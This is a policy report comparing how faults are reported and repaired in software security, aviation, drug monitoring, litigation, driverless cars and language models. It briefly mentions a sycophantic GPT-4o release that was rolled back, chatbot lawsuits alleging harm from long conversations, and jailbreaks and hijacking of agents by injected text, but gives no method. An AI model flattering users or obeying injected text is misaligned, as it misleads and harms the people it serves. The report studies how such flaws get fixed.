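After a patch, programmers can still make the same mistake elsewhere. Memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch, are a common example. C and C++ mostly leave it to programmers to prevent these flaws. Rust, a newer language, rejects most such code before the program runs and checks much of the rest while it runs.

Google began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust and other safer languages. The number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all new Android flaws fell from 76% in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). Because the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, the drop in their share wasn't only due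 to other flaws becoming more common.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Google (2024) explains that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, and that the number remaining in a piece of code declines exponentially as it ages. If half of the flaws disappear every h years, the share left after t years is:

2^(−t/h)

If engineers fixed half of the remaining flaws every two years, a figure chosen only for illustration, code written six years ago would have an eighth of its original flaws. Rewriting it would take a lot of work and remove relatively few flaws. Writing new code in a safer language prevents most memory-safety flaws in that code, while engineers gradually find and fix those in the old code.

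*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates that Google's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it is based on one potential flaw in about 5 million lines, and researchers have had less time to search that code. Still, Google would have to find hundreds more such flaws in the Rust code before the difference fell to tenfold.

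Google's engineers caught that one flaw before any public release and treated it as a near miss. They gave it a CVE number so that the repair would receive priority. They also found that another Android protection would have stopped attackers from using the flaw and had turned a silent error into a visible crash. The crash report had not made the cause clear, so they improved the reports. They also began preparing new training on the parts of Rust where programmers can bypass its checks.

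The switch to Rust also made Google's engineers more productive. They had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code. These savings, which airlines don't get from installing ADS-B In, may be one reason Google acted without a law requiring it to.

Vulnerability disclosure contributed to this change by building a public record of flaws. Project Zero publishes technical details partly so that engineers can design out whole classes of mistakes. But a vendor cannot change its programming language within a finder's 90-day deadline. Android's improvement took about six years and depended on a company willing to change how its engineers work.

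### More flaws than people to handle them

The CVE catalogue is used worldwide but depends on US government funding. In April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit that runs it, warned that its contract would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the programme, extended the contract at the last moment. In June 2026, lawmakers were planning to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). Two months later, officials warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

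The programme has to adapt because the number of CVEs is rising steeply. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical. They objected that the plan did not address software identifiers, which help users check whether they have the affected product. CISA had also not released the baseline figures that outsiders would need to judge whether quality was improving. NIST has asked the public how to modernise its own vulnerability database (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

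AI systems that search for flaws are adding to the reports vendors have to handle. One of them, Big Sleep, was developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero and follows the same disclosure deadlines as the human researchers. AI can make a flaw much easier to find, but the vendor still has to confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. From 25 August to 30 October 2026, Project Zero sent Apple 43 reports, about half as many as it sent from 2019 to 2021. Project Zero does not state how it found these flaws, and many are in the same image software, so they may share causes. But if reports keep arriving faster than engineers can deal with them, vendors will have to rush their patches or miss more deadlines.

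The European Union has added legal duties to these customs through its Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to most products with digital elements sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. As adopted in 2024, the act requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

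Manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, when the act applies in full, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. The reporting duty covers flaws that vendors have strong reasons to hide, but not flaws that a researcher finds before any attacker uses them, so the finder's own deadline remains important for those.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

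AI companies have adopted disclosure unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for the people who find them, and a way to send each report to every company it concerns, since one flaw can affect models from several developers. A follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53, and only three systems let people report anonymously. The paper found little evidence that developers told competitors about flaws that might affect the competitors' models too. Someone who wants every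 affected developer to know about a flaw therefore has to find and fill in several different forms.

FLARE-AI is a single form meant to replace that work. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can be a crime, even as evidence, the form does not accept reports involving it and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the finder can create a report with six required answers and send it to many developers, coordinators and databases at once. Further questions cover details that help engineers reproduce the problem, such as the exact version of the model and whether the finder reached it through a website or another company's product.

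Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI should shorten the time between finding a flaw and reporting it, but developers still need a reason to act on the reports they receive.

Finders also need protection, because a developer can sue a researcher whose tests break its terms of use, or close her account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, gave outside evaluators comprehensive protection. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but testing a model for biased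 or harmful answers may not count as security research.

In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published standard safe-harbour terms for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reports that the terms cover AI safety and unintended behaviour that can affect security. They apply only to companies that adopt them. A regulator protects pilots who report to NASA, but an AI researcher usually has to rely on a promise from the company whose product she is criticising.

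### What AI bounty programmes exclude

Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the companies they studied had bug bounties, which are programmes that pay people to report flaws. These programmes readily accept reports of familiar security problems, such as one customer gaining access to another's data, but are much less likely to accept reports about a model's output. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its developer's safety rules, only three accepted them. One in seven of the policies that mentioned hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, accepted those. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and 12 excluded them.

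Some companies said they made these exclusions because the behaviour was normal for a language model, had no security impact, or could not be reproduced reliably. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. These reasons make sense for a security team, whose job is to stop one person from attacking another. But Piao and colleagues found that most public AI incidents concern the content systems produce. The Garcia and Raine suits allege harms from long conversations, not from an intruder, so a traditional security bounty would probably not have paid anyone to report them.

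OpenAI widened its programme in March 2026 with a separate bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty covers cases in which an attacker uses text to take control of another person's AI agent, as well as agents that take other harmful actions. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI invites selected researchers to look for some of them privately. In 2026, OpenAI raised the top reward in its programme on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000.

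OpenAI may also pay for other flaws, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Ordinary software usually meets the second condition, because an engineer can change the faulty lines. There may be no such steps for correcting a harmful tendency in a model, and a repair that seems to work may not last. Publishing the flaw after 90 days would put little useful pressure on a developer that does not know how to fix it.

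The bounty also requires an attack on someone's agent to succeed at least half the time. This helps engineers confirm the flaw, but a similar threshold for harmful conversations would exclude nearly all rare harms. A researcher could not reproduce such a harm on demand, even if a very widely used product injured dozens of people that way each week.

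## Which of the four changes designs fastest, and why?

Vulnerability disclosure is usually the fastest way to get from a report to a repaired product. Aviation investigations take longer but can address causes that a patch would not fix, such as how a regulator plans its routes. Drug regulators can act quickly once they have a signal, but they mostly change labels and prescribing. Lawsuits are generally the slowest, although they sometimes expose what a company has hidden or overlooked.

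In the table, an asterisk marks weak evidence: figures from single cases, or from samples that are probably not typical.

| | Vulnerability disclosure | Aviation | Drug monitoring | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A flaw, usually before any harm | A crash, close call or hazard | A suspected reaction | An injury |
| Who reports | Security researchers | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, airlines | Doctors, patients, manufacturers | Injured people and their lawyers |
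| Do near misses count? | Yes, as do flaws that have not caused any event | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Time to detection | Unknown | Immediate for a crash, sometimes years for a pattern of close calls* | Median of 8 years from launch to first published report, for drugs later withdrawn (4 years for those launched after 1960)* | Often years* |
| Detection to action | 48–67 days on average for a patch* | From 9 days (a warning to pilots) to 11 years (closing a helicopter route)* | Median of 1–5 months for a decision on a signal, and 6 years from first published report to withdrawal (3 years for drugs launched after 1960)* | About 3 years from lawsuit to recall at GM* |
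| Action to uptake | Weeks to months, and some users never update* | By a legal deadline if the FAA orders the change | From immediate to never | No good figures |
| Does the product change? | Nearly always | Sometimes, but often only procedures | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Who can compel the change? | Usually nobody, but the finder can publish | The FAA | The medicines regulator | A court, though most suits seek money |

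### Where the time goes

In drug monitoring, much of the delay comes before a regulator has anything to decide. *A description of signals during the first 18 months* (2014) examined 125 signals that went to the EU's drug safety committee in 2012 and 2013. The drugs had been on the market for a median of 12 years, but the committee took a median of only 30 days to reach a decision. That is shorter than the average wait for a software patch, though some decisions only opened a longer procedure. The median time from confirming a signal to recommending a way to reduce the risk was five months over the system's first six years, according to EMA's *Six-year review shows success of the EU signal management system*.

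For three American drugs in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, the FDA first warned about a newly discovered harm 20 to 30 months after the drug went on sale. Each label changed two to five months after the warning.

A new label may not change what doctors do, or may change it in unexpected ways. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012) reviewed 49 studies and found that some FDA warnings had strong, immediate effects, while many had a delayed effect or none. When the agency advised closer monitoring of patients, doctors generally prescribed the drug less, but they increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* found that an alert about fast-acting fentanyl had a limited effect in its first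 year in the Spanish province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife, and that use changed substantially only after the authorities imposed stricter measures.

In aviation, the longest wait often comes after investigators have found the cause. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says it usually takes several years to close a recommendation. Since 2000 the board has sent the FAA 1,396 recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of them ended with a response the board considered unacceptable, or with a new recommendation after another crash. Six months after the final report on the Washington collision, the NTSB's chair said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps behind the crash, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). The FAA will not decide whether to change the airport's hourly arrival rate until it completes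 an analysis in 2027, The Air Current reports.

### Why software gets repaired sooner

Copying a repaired program costs almost nothing, whereas a new drug needs new trials and new cockpit equipment has to be installed in thousands of aircraft. But some cheap repairs also take years. The FAA removed the helicopter route from its charts three days after the NTSB asked, but controllers had first proposed moving or eliminating it in 2013. GM put a better ignition switch into new cars more than seven years before it recalled the cars with the old switch.

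How fast a design changes also depends on the maker's control over products already in use. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for everyone at once, but many Windows computers still lacked Microsoft's patch two months after its release, when the WannaCry worm infected them. In aviation, regulators can use their legal authority to make up for a lack of technical control, as the FAA did when it required the new software in every 737 MAX that returned to service.

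Software faults are also easier to reproduce. An engineer can often trigger a reported flaw on her own computer and check that the patch removes it. A doctor who suspects that a painkiller causes heart attacks can't test this by trying to cause them in patients. EMA reports that European reviewers went through more than 26,000 potential signals in six years, and that the safety committee assessed 453. By contrast, of the flaws Project Zero reported, vendors fixed 97% within the deadline or its short extension. But knowing the cause doesn't guarantee a quick repair. The FAA understood the MAX's software fault within weeks of the first crash, but the repaired aircraft didn't return to service until two years after that crash.

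Fixed deadlines probably explain part of the gap too. The best evidence comes from comparing software fixes before and after deadlines were introduced, because the cost of a patch and the ease of reproducing a flaw stay roughly constant. Before Google's researchers set deadlines, many fixes took over six months, but vendors fixed 85% of flaws on time under the 90-day limit. Vendors also began to release updates more often over those years, which may explain some of the improvement. The NTSB can criticise a slow reply to a recommendation, but it cannot set a binding date for carrying it out.

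Protection for reporters explains less of the difference in speed. Security researchers have weaker protection than pilots, yet their reports lead to faster repairs. The controllers in Washington felt comfortable filing confidential reports, but the dangerous route stayed open. Protection doesn't guarantee participation either. Wei and Heim describe a confidential reporting system for American railroads that NASA runs on the model of its aviation system. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

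A combination of these factors probably explains the speed. Low costs and reproducible faults let vendors repair software within two months, and the finder's deadline gives them a reason to do it. A deadline would achieve much less if nobody knew how to make the repair.

### Is the comparison fair?

Any ranking is open to the objection that the systems deal with different harms and measure time from different starting points. Project Zero starts counting when it reports a flaw, which may have been in the code for years. The figures for withdrawn drugs start with a published report of an injury. Software repairs would look much slower if they were timed from the day the flawed code reached users. The ranking is therefore reasonable for the time from report to repair, but not for the whole process from first harm to uptake of the repair.

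Lawsuits are usually slower than regulators, but the Melton family's expert discovered GM's ignition switch change before the federal road safety regulator did. Lawsuits over chatbots have also raised harms from long conversations. Most security bounties would exclude reports of these harms, so their speed would not help fix them.

Fast repairs can also be shallow. The FAA warned MAX pilots nine days after the first crash, but the warning left the faulty software in place. A patch usually removes one flaw. Google needed about six years to remove most memory-safety flaws from new Android code. Deeper investigation also takes time. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the NTSB took until June 2025 to complete its investigation. It found that the jet had left the factory without four critical bolts and made recommendations about the manufacturing failure responsible.

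Still, a company can make a quick repair first and a deeper one later. Suppose a software component produces four similar flaws a year at regular intervals, and each patch takes 50 days to reach users. A redesign would take two years and remove all flaws of that kind. These invented numbers allow a comparison of total exposure over six years, measured in flaw-days (one flaw open for one day).

| Approach | Calculation | Flaw-days |
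|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 24 flaws × 50 days | 1,200 |
| Redesign only | 8 flaws × 365 days on average | 2,920 |
| Patches until the redesign is ready | 8 flaws × 50 days | 400 |

Making both a quick repair and a deeper one is much better than making either alone. But the quick repair may make the deeper one seem less urgent, or use up the engineers' time. The MAX warning made the new software seem less urgent, because it made flying the aircraft in the meantime seem acceptable.

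### Learning and accountability in nine industries

A system that is good at learning may be bad at holding anyone responsible. Wei and Heim examined this conflict in nine American industries with established incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the literature on these industries and on AI governance, then developed a framework with seven dimensions:

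- **Policy goal:** learning or accountability.
- **Actors:** who submits reports and who receives them.
- **Type of incident:** safety, security or rights, such as a violation of civil liberties.
- **Level of risk:** a hazard within the system, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or compulsory reporting.
- **Anonymity:** whether everyone who sees the report, only trusted people or nobody else knows who sent it.
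- **Action after a report:** sharing it with trusted parties, publishing it, auditing or investigating, or penalising someone.

Wei and Heim used these dimensions to classify selected reporting systems and look for common practices, and found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare. They chose the systems deliberately rather than at random, so "rare" describes the practices they found, not a measured frequency. They also did not compare how quickly the systems led to repairs, or whether the benefits of reporting justified its costs.

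The conflict is probably strongest when the person who knows about a fault could be punished for it. Pilots often report their own mistakes, whereas doctors who report drug reactions and security researchers who report flaws are usually describing faults in somebody else's product. Doctors face the same risk as pilots when they report errors in their own care. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit.

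Accountability can also make people safer when reporting is compulsory, though companies may take advantage of gaps in the rules. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because they deterred unsafe practices. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

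Wei and Heim note that regulators may also be reluctant to ask for reports that could damage their own reputations. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate. The FAA held two of these roles over Washington, where it both regulated and ran air traffic control.

### Evidence from one system can help another

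Separate systems can still learn from one another. Lawsuits supplied missing facts to the NTSB after the 2004 Cessna crash and to GM's own investigators. Anaesthetists learned from insurers' old claims how injuries happen.

Using several sources can also make the count more complete. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. For drug reactions, the median estimate is that 94% go unreported. Wildlife collisions are easier to recognise than drug reactions, so the number of reporting channels cannot explain the whole difference.

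Evidence from several kinds of source can also make a regulator more willing to act. In the study of EU drug signals by Insani and colleagues, 18 of the 20 signals supported by at least three types of source led to new product information, compared with 83 of the other 152. The size of the effect is uncertain because the first group had only 20 signals.

Legal rules and private agreements can stop evidence from moving between systems. The ban on using NTSB reports in lawsuits at least helps keep the agency's investigations separate from disputes over blame, but confidential settlements can hide a known defect from regulators and other victims. Wei and Heim add that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, leaving investigators with less evidence even if they later get full access to the files.

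## What have driverless cars shown about repairing a learned system in use?

In the United States, makers of driverless cars must report crashes, a regulator can order a recall, and a company can send new software to its whole fleet within days. The older systems have these features only separately. Much of a driverless car's behaviour comes from training on examples, as a language model's does, so repairing it may take more than correcting a faulty line of code.

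### Who has to report a crash, and when

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies to named companies, including carmakers, developers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human pays attention throughout.

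The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- **Within five days of learning about it:** someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. With an automated driving system, a crash also counts if any vehicle needed towing.
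- **By the 15th of the following month:** a less serious crash of a car with an automated driving system, if it probably did more than $1,000 of damage. Smaller damage counts too if the car hit another vehicle or an object, or if no other vehicle was involved.

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not checked the facts. The company therefore cannot delay its report until it has finished its own investigation. A late or untruthful report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

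Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's chief counsel said the agency wanted companies to "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The amendment gave companies four more days to report, which matters little when engineers need weeks to repair a fault.

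A more serious gap is that the order covers only crashes. If a car drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the company does not have to report it. NHTSA can still investigate, but it has to hear about it some other way. The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven, and NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

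### What a recall means when the repair is an update

American law treats driving software as vehicle equipment. A company that finds a safety defect in it must tell NHTSA and provide a remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. A driverless taxi company usually owns its whole fleet, so it can install the repair itself, whereas GM had to notify the owners of cars with faulty ignition switches.

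In such cases the recall is mainly a public record. The company tells NHTSA how many vehicles have the defect, what it knew and when, and what the remedy is. It may file this report after every car has the new software or before the software exists.

On 20 April 2026 an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. That day Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, describes this as an interim remedy while the company developed a final one. NHTSA accepted the recall but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

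The restriction worked like a partial grounding, which was possible because a car that handles floods badly is no more dangerous on a dry road. The FAA could not have restricted the 737 MAX in the same way, because a sensor could fail on any flight.

### Cruise reports on time but leaves out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to move out of traffic instead of staying still.

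A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, about six hours after the crash, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. More than 100 employees knew before the company met officials later that day. Staff did not mention the dragging at those meetings. They intended to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

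| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since crash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Cruise gives NHTSA the full video, and a written report that omits the dragging | 1 |
| 11 October | Cruise's second written report omits it too | 9 |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 14 |
| 24 October | California suspends Cruise's driverless permit | 22 |
| 26 October | Cruise pauses its driverless fleet | 24 |
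| 2 November | Cruise completes a recall report covering 950 vehicles | 31 |
| 3 November | Cruise first describes the dragging in a crash report | 32 |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to mislead anyone. However, Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, and it did not interview the regulators. NHTSA took a harsher view in its *Consent Order* of September 2024, which asserts that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million.

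Cruise met the one-day deadline with an incomplete report, so the deadline did not help here. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested, according to SFist's *Feds issue consent order to Cruise with $1.5 million penalty* (2024). If NHTSA had relied on Cruise's written account, it would have known that a car hit a pedestrian, but not that the car then made a second, avoidable mistake.

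Cruise spent three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often this could happen. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of driving five million miles without such a collision is about 61% at the higher rate and about 95% at the lower rate, so road testing on that scale would probably have missed the fault.

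Cruise said that with its new software the car would have stayed still. It installed the update in test cars with human supervisors and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before service resumed. But NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

That investigation began with two crash reports and two public reports of cars getting too close to pedestrians. Cruise later identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of them collisions. The company's files therefore held many near misses that the crash-reporting order did not require it to report to the regulator.

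### Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars were designed to follow this rule, but they also had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025 the company widely deployed new software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus, and the car drove past. An update had introduced the fault, as with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

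Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. A school bus incident in Atlanta that day reached the news, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release an urgent update, which it installed in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

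Waymo's whole process took 56 days: 38 to decide on the update, six to check it and begin installing it, and 12 to reach every car. Software vendors take about that long just to produce a patch for a flaw reported by Project Zero. Waymo did not decide on a recall until 2 December, and it filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair.

By then it was clear that the repair had not solved the whole problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain another case on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software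 recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, because every car had it by then.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus for a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The November update could not have prevented this, because it corrected the car's reasoning about blocking the bus but left the car dependent on a human's answer.

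Waymo had repaired one cause of its cars failing to stop, but a child crossing the road needs every car to stop, regardless of what might cause it to keep going. To achieve that, the repair would have had to cover the remote workers as well as the software.

### Freeway closures in spring and autumn

Waymo had a similar experience with road works. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars learned about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Some failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

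Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it decided on a recall, began installing new software and returned to freeways. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards, and slowed cars that might be in one. Every car had the update by 29 June, 79 days after the first event in Phoenix.

The failures returned in autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said these caused no collisions or injuries. Another Waymo car tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to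 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other cities too.

Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for how the cars handled closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed the second problem with software before it filed, but was still working on a remedy for the first. In the meantime, it kept the cars off freeways.

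It isn't clear whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as those in spring. Road crews arrange cones, signs and trucks differently at every site, so a car can handle the closures in its tests and still misread a new one. Engineers who repair language models face the same problem when users reword a request.

### What miles can and cannot measure

Waymo can compare its safety with that of human drivers because it knows how far its cars have travelled:

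reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. More recently it has claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on a fair comparison with human drivers, since crash rates differ between city streets and freeways and people do not report every minor crash. But outsiders can check Waymo's crash count against the reports NHTSA publishes, which makes the comparison much easier to test than a bare count of incidents.

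A good average can hide a specific fault. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school bus fault, so the fault did not affect its crash rate. The rate of violations per stopped bus is more useful here than the rate per mile. If a fleet drives a million miles, meets 200 stopped school buses and passes ten of them, it breaks the law at one bus in 20, even though it does so only ten times in a million miles. Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on its recall. Human drivers can also do badly in this comparison, as on 12 January, when five other vehicles passed the Austin bus.

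### Why the loop was short, and who could check it

Waymo saved the most time at the end of the repair process because it owned its fleet. Once it had an update, it needed about two weeks to install it in every car, and there were no private owners who could ignore it. Detailed logs helped earlier in the process, because engineers could replay what a car had detected and simulate what new software would have done, whereas investigators of drug reactions have nothing comparable.

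The effect of NHTSA's power to order recalls is less clear. Waymo decided to repair the school bus fault before it decided to recall the software, but NHTSA had already been investigating for 13 days and may have influenced the decision to repair. California's permits had a more obvious effect. The DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road and Waymo's off the freeway without first finding the cause of a fault or waiting for a repair.

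Regulators also had evidence from outside the companies. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, so the school district could contradict Waymo's assurance that its updates were working. In the Cruise case, though, the most important evidence was the company's own video, and NHTSA had to ask for it.

The consent order with Cruise was meant to reduce that dependence. It required the company to report every 90 days on the miles its cars had driven in each postcode, important software updates, and known traffic violations, whether or not police had issued a ticket. From reports like these, NHTSA would have learned of the school bus fault, which update introduced it and how much driving was involved. The general order still does not require other companies to file them.

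## How is a general-purpose AI model repaired, and when does the repair hold?

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user within about a day, whereas Waymo needed 12 days to update its cars. But Waymo's repair removed only one cause of the school bus violations. Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because people use one model for many different tasks.

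### Six places to intervene

A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but also on the system prompt and the software around the model. A developer can change any of these, and the options are listed below, roughly from fastest to slowest.

1. Roll back or withdraw a version. The developer sends requests to an earlier version or switches the product off. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, because it wanted to keep the service stable. Users lose whatever the newer version did better, and the older version's faults return. Checking is fairly easy, since the older version already has a record of real use.
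2. Change the system prompt. An edit can take effect within hours, but it applies to every conversation, including those that had no problem. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Engineers can check a prompt as Anthropic did, by deleting one line at a time and rerunning the tests.
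3. Add a filter. A separate program checks requests or replies and blocks the harmful ones. A list of forbidden words takes hours to add, but a filter that judges meaning needs labelled examples and more testing. Filters also block harmless conversations, so developers have to measure both kinds of error.
4. Train further on examples. The developer shows the model good answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers likelier. A training run can take under an hour for a small model, though finding examples that work takes longer. The same weights support other abilities, so the developer also has to test skills that seem unrelated.
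5. Change the training data or objective. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Removing a bad signal can correct the cause of a fault, but the developer has to repeat part of the training, and the remaining signals may then push the model in a new direction. Checking means testing the retrained model for the old fault and for new ones.
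6. Train a new model. This takes months and can change any behaviour, so the developer has to run every test again.

A rare harm is hard to filter out without also blocking many harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

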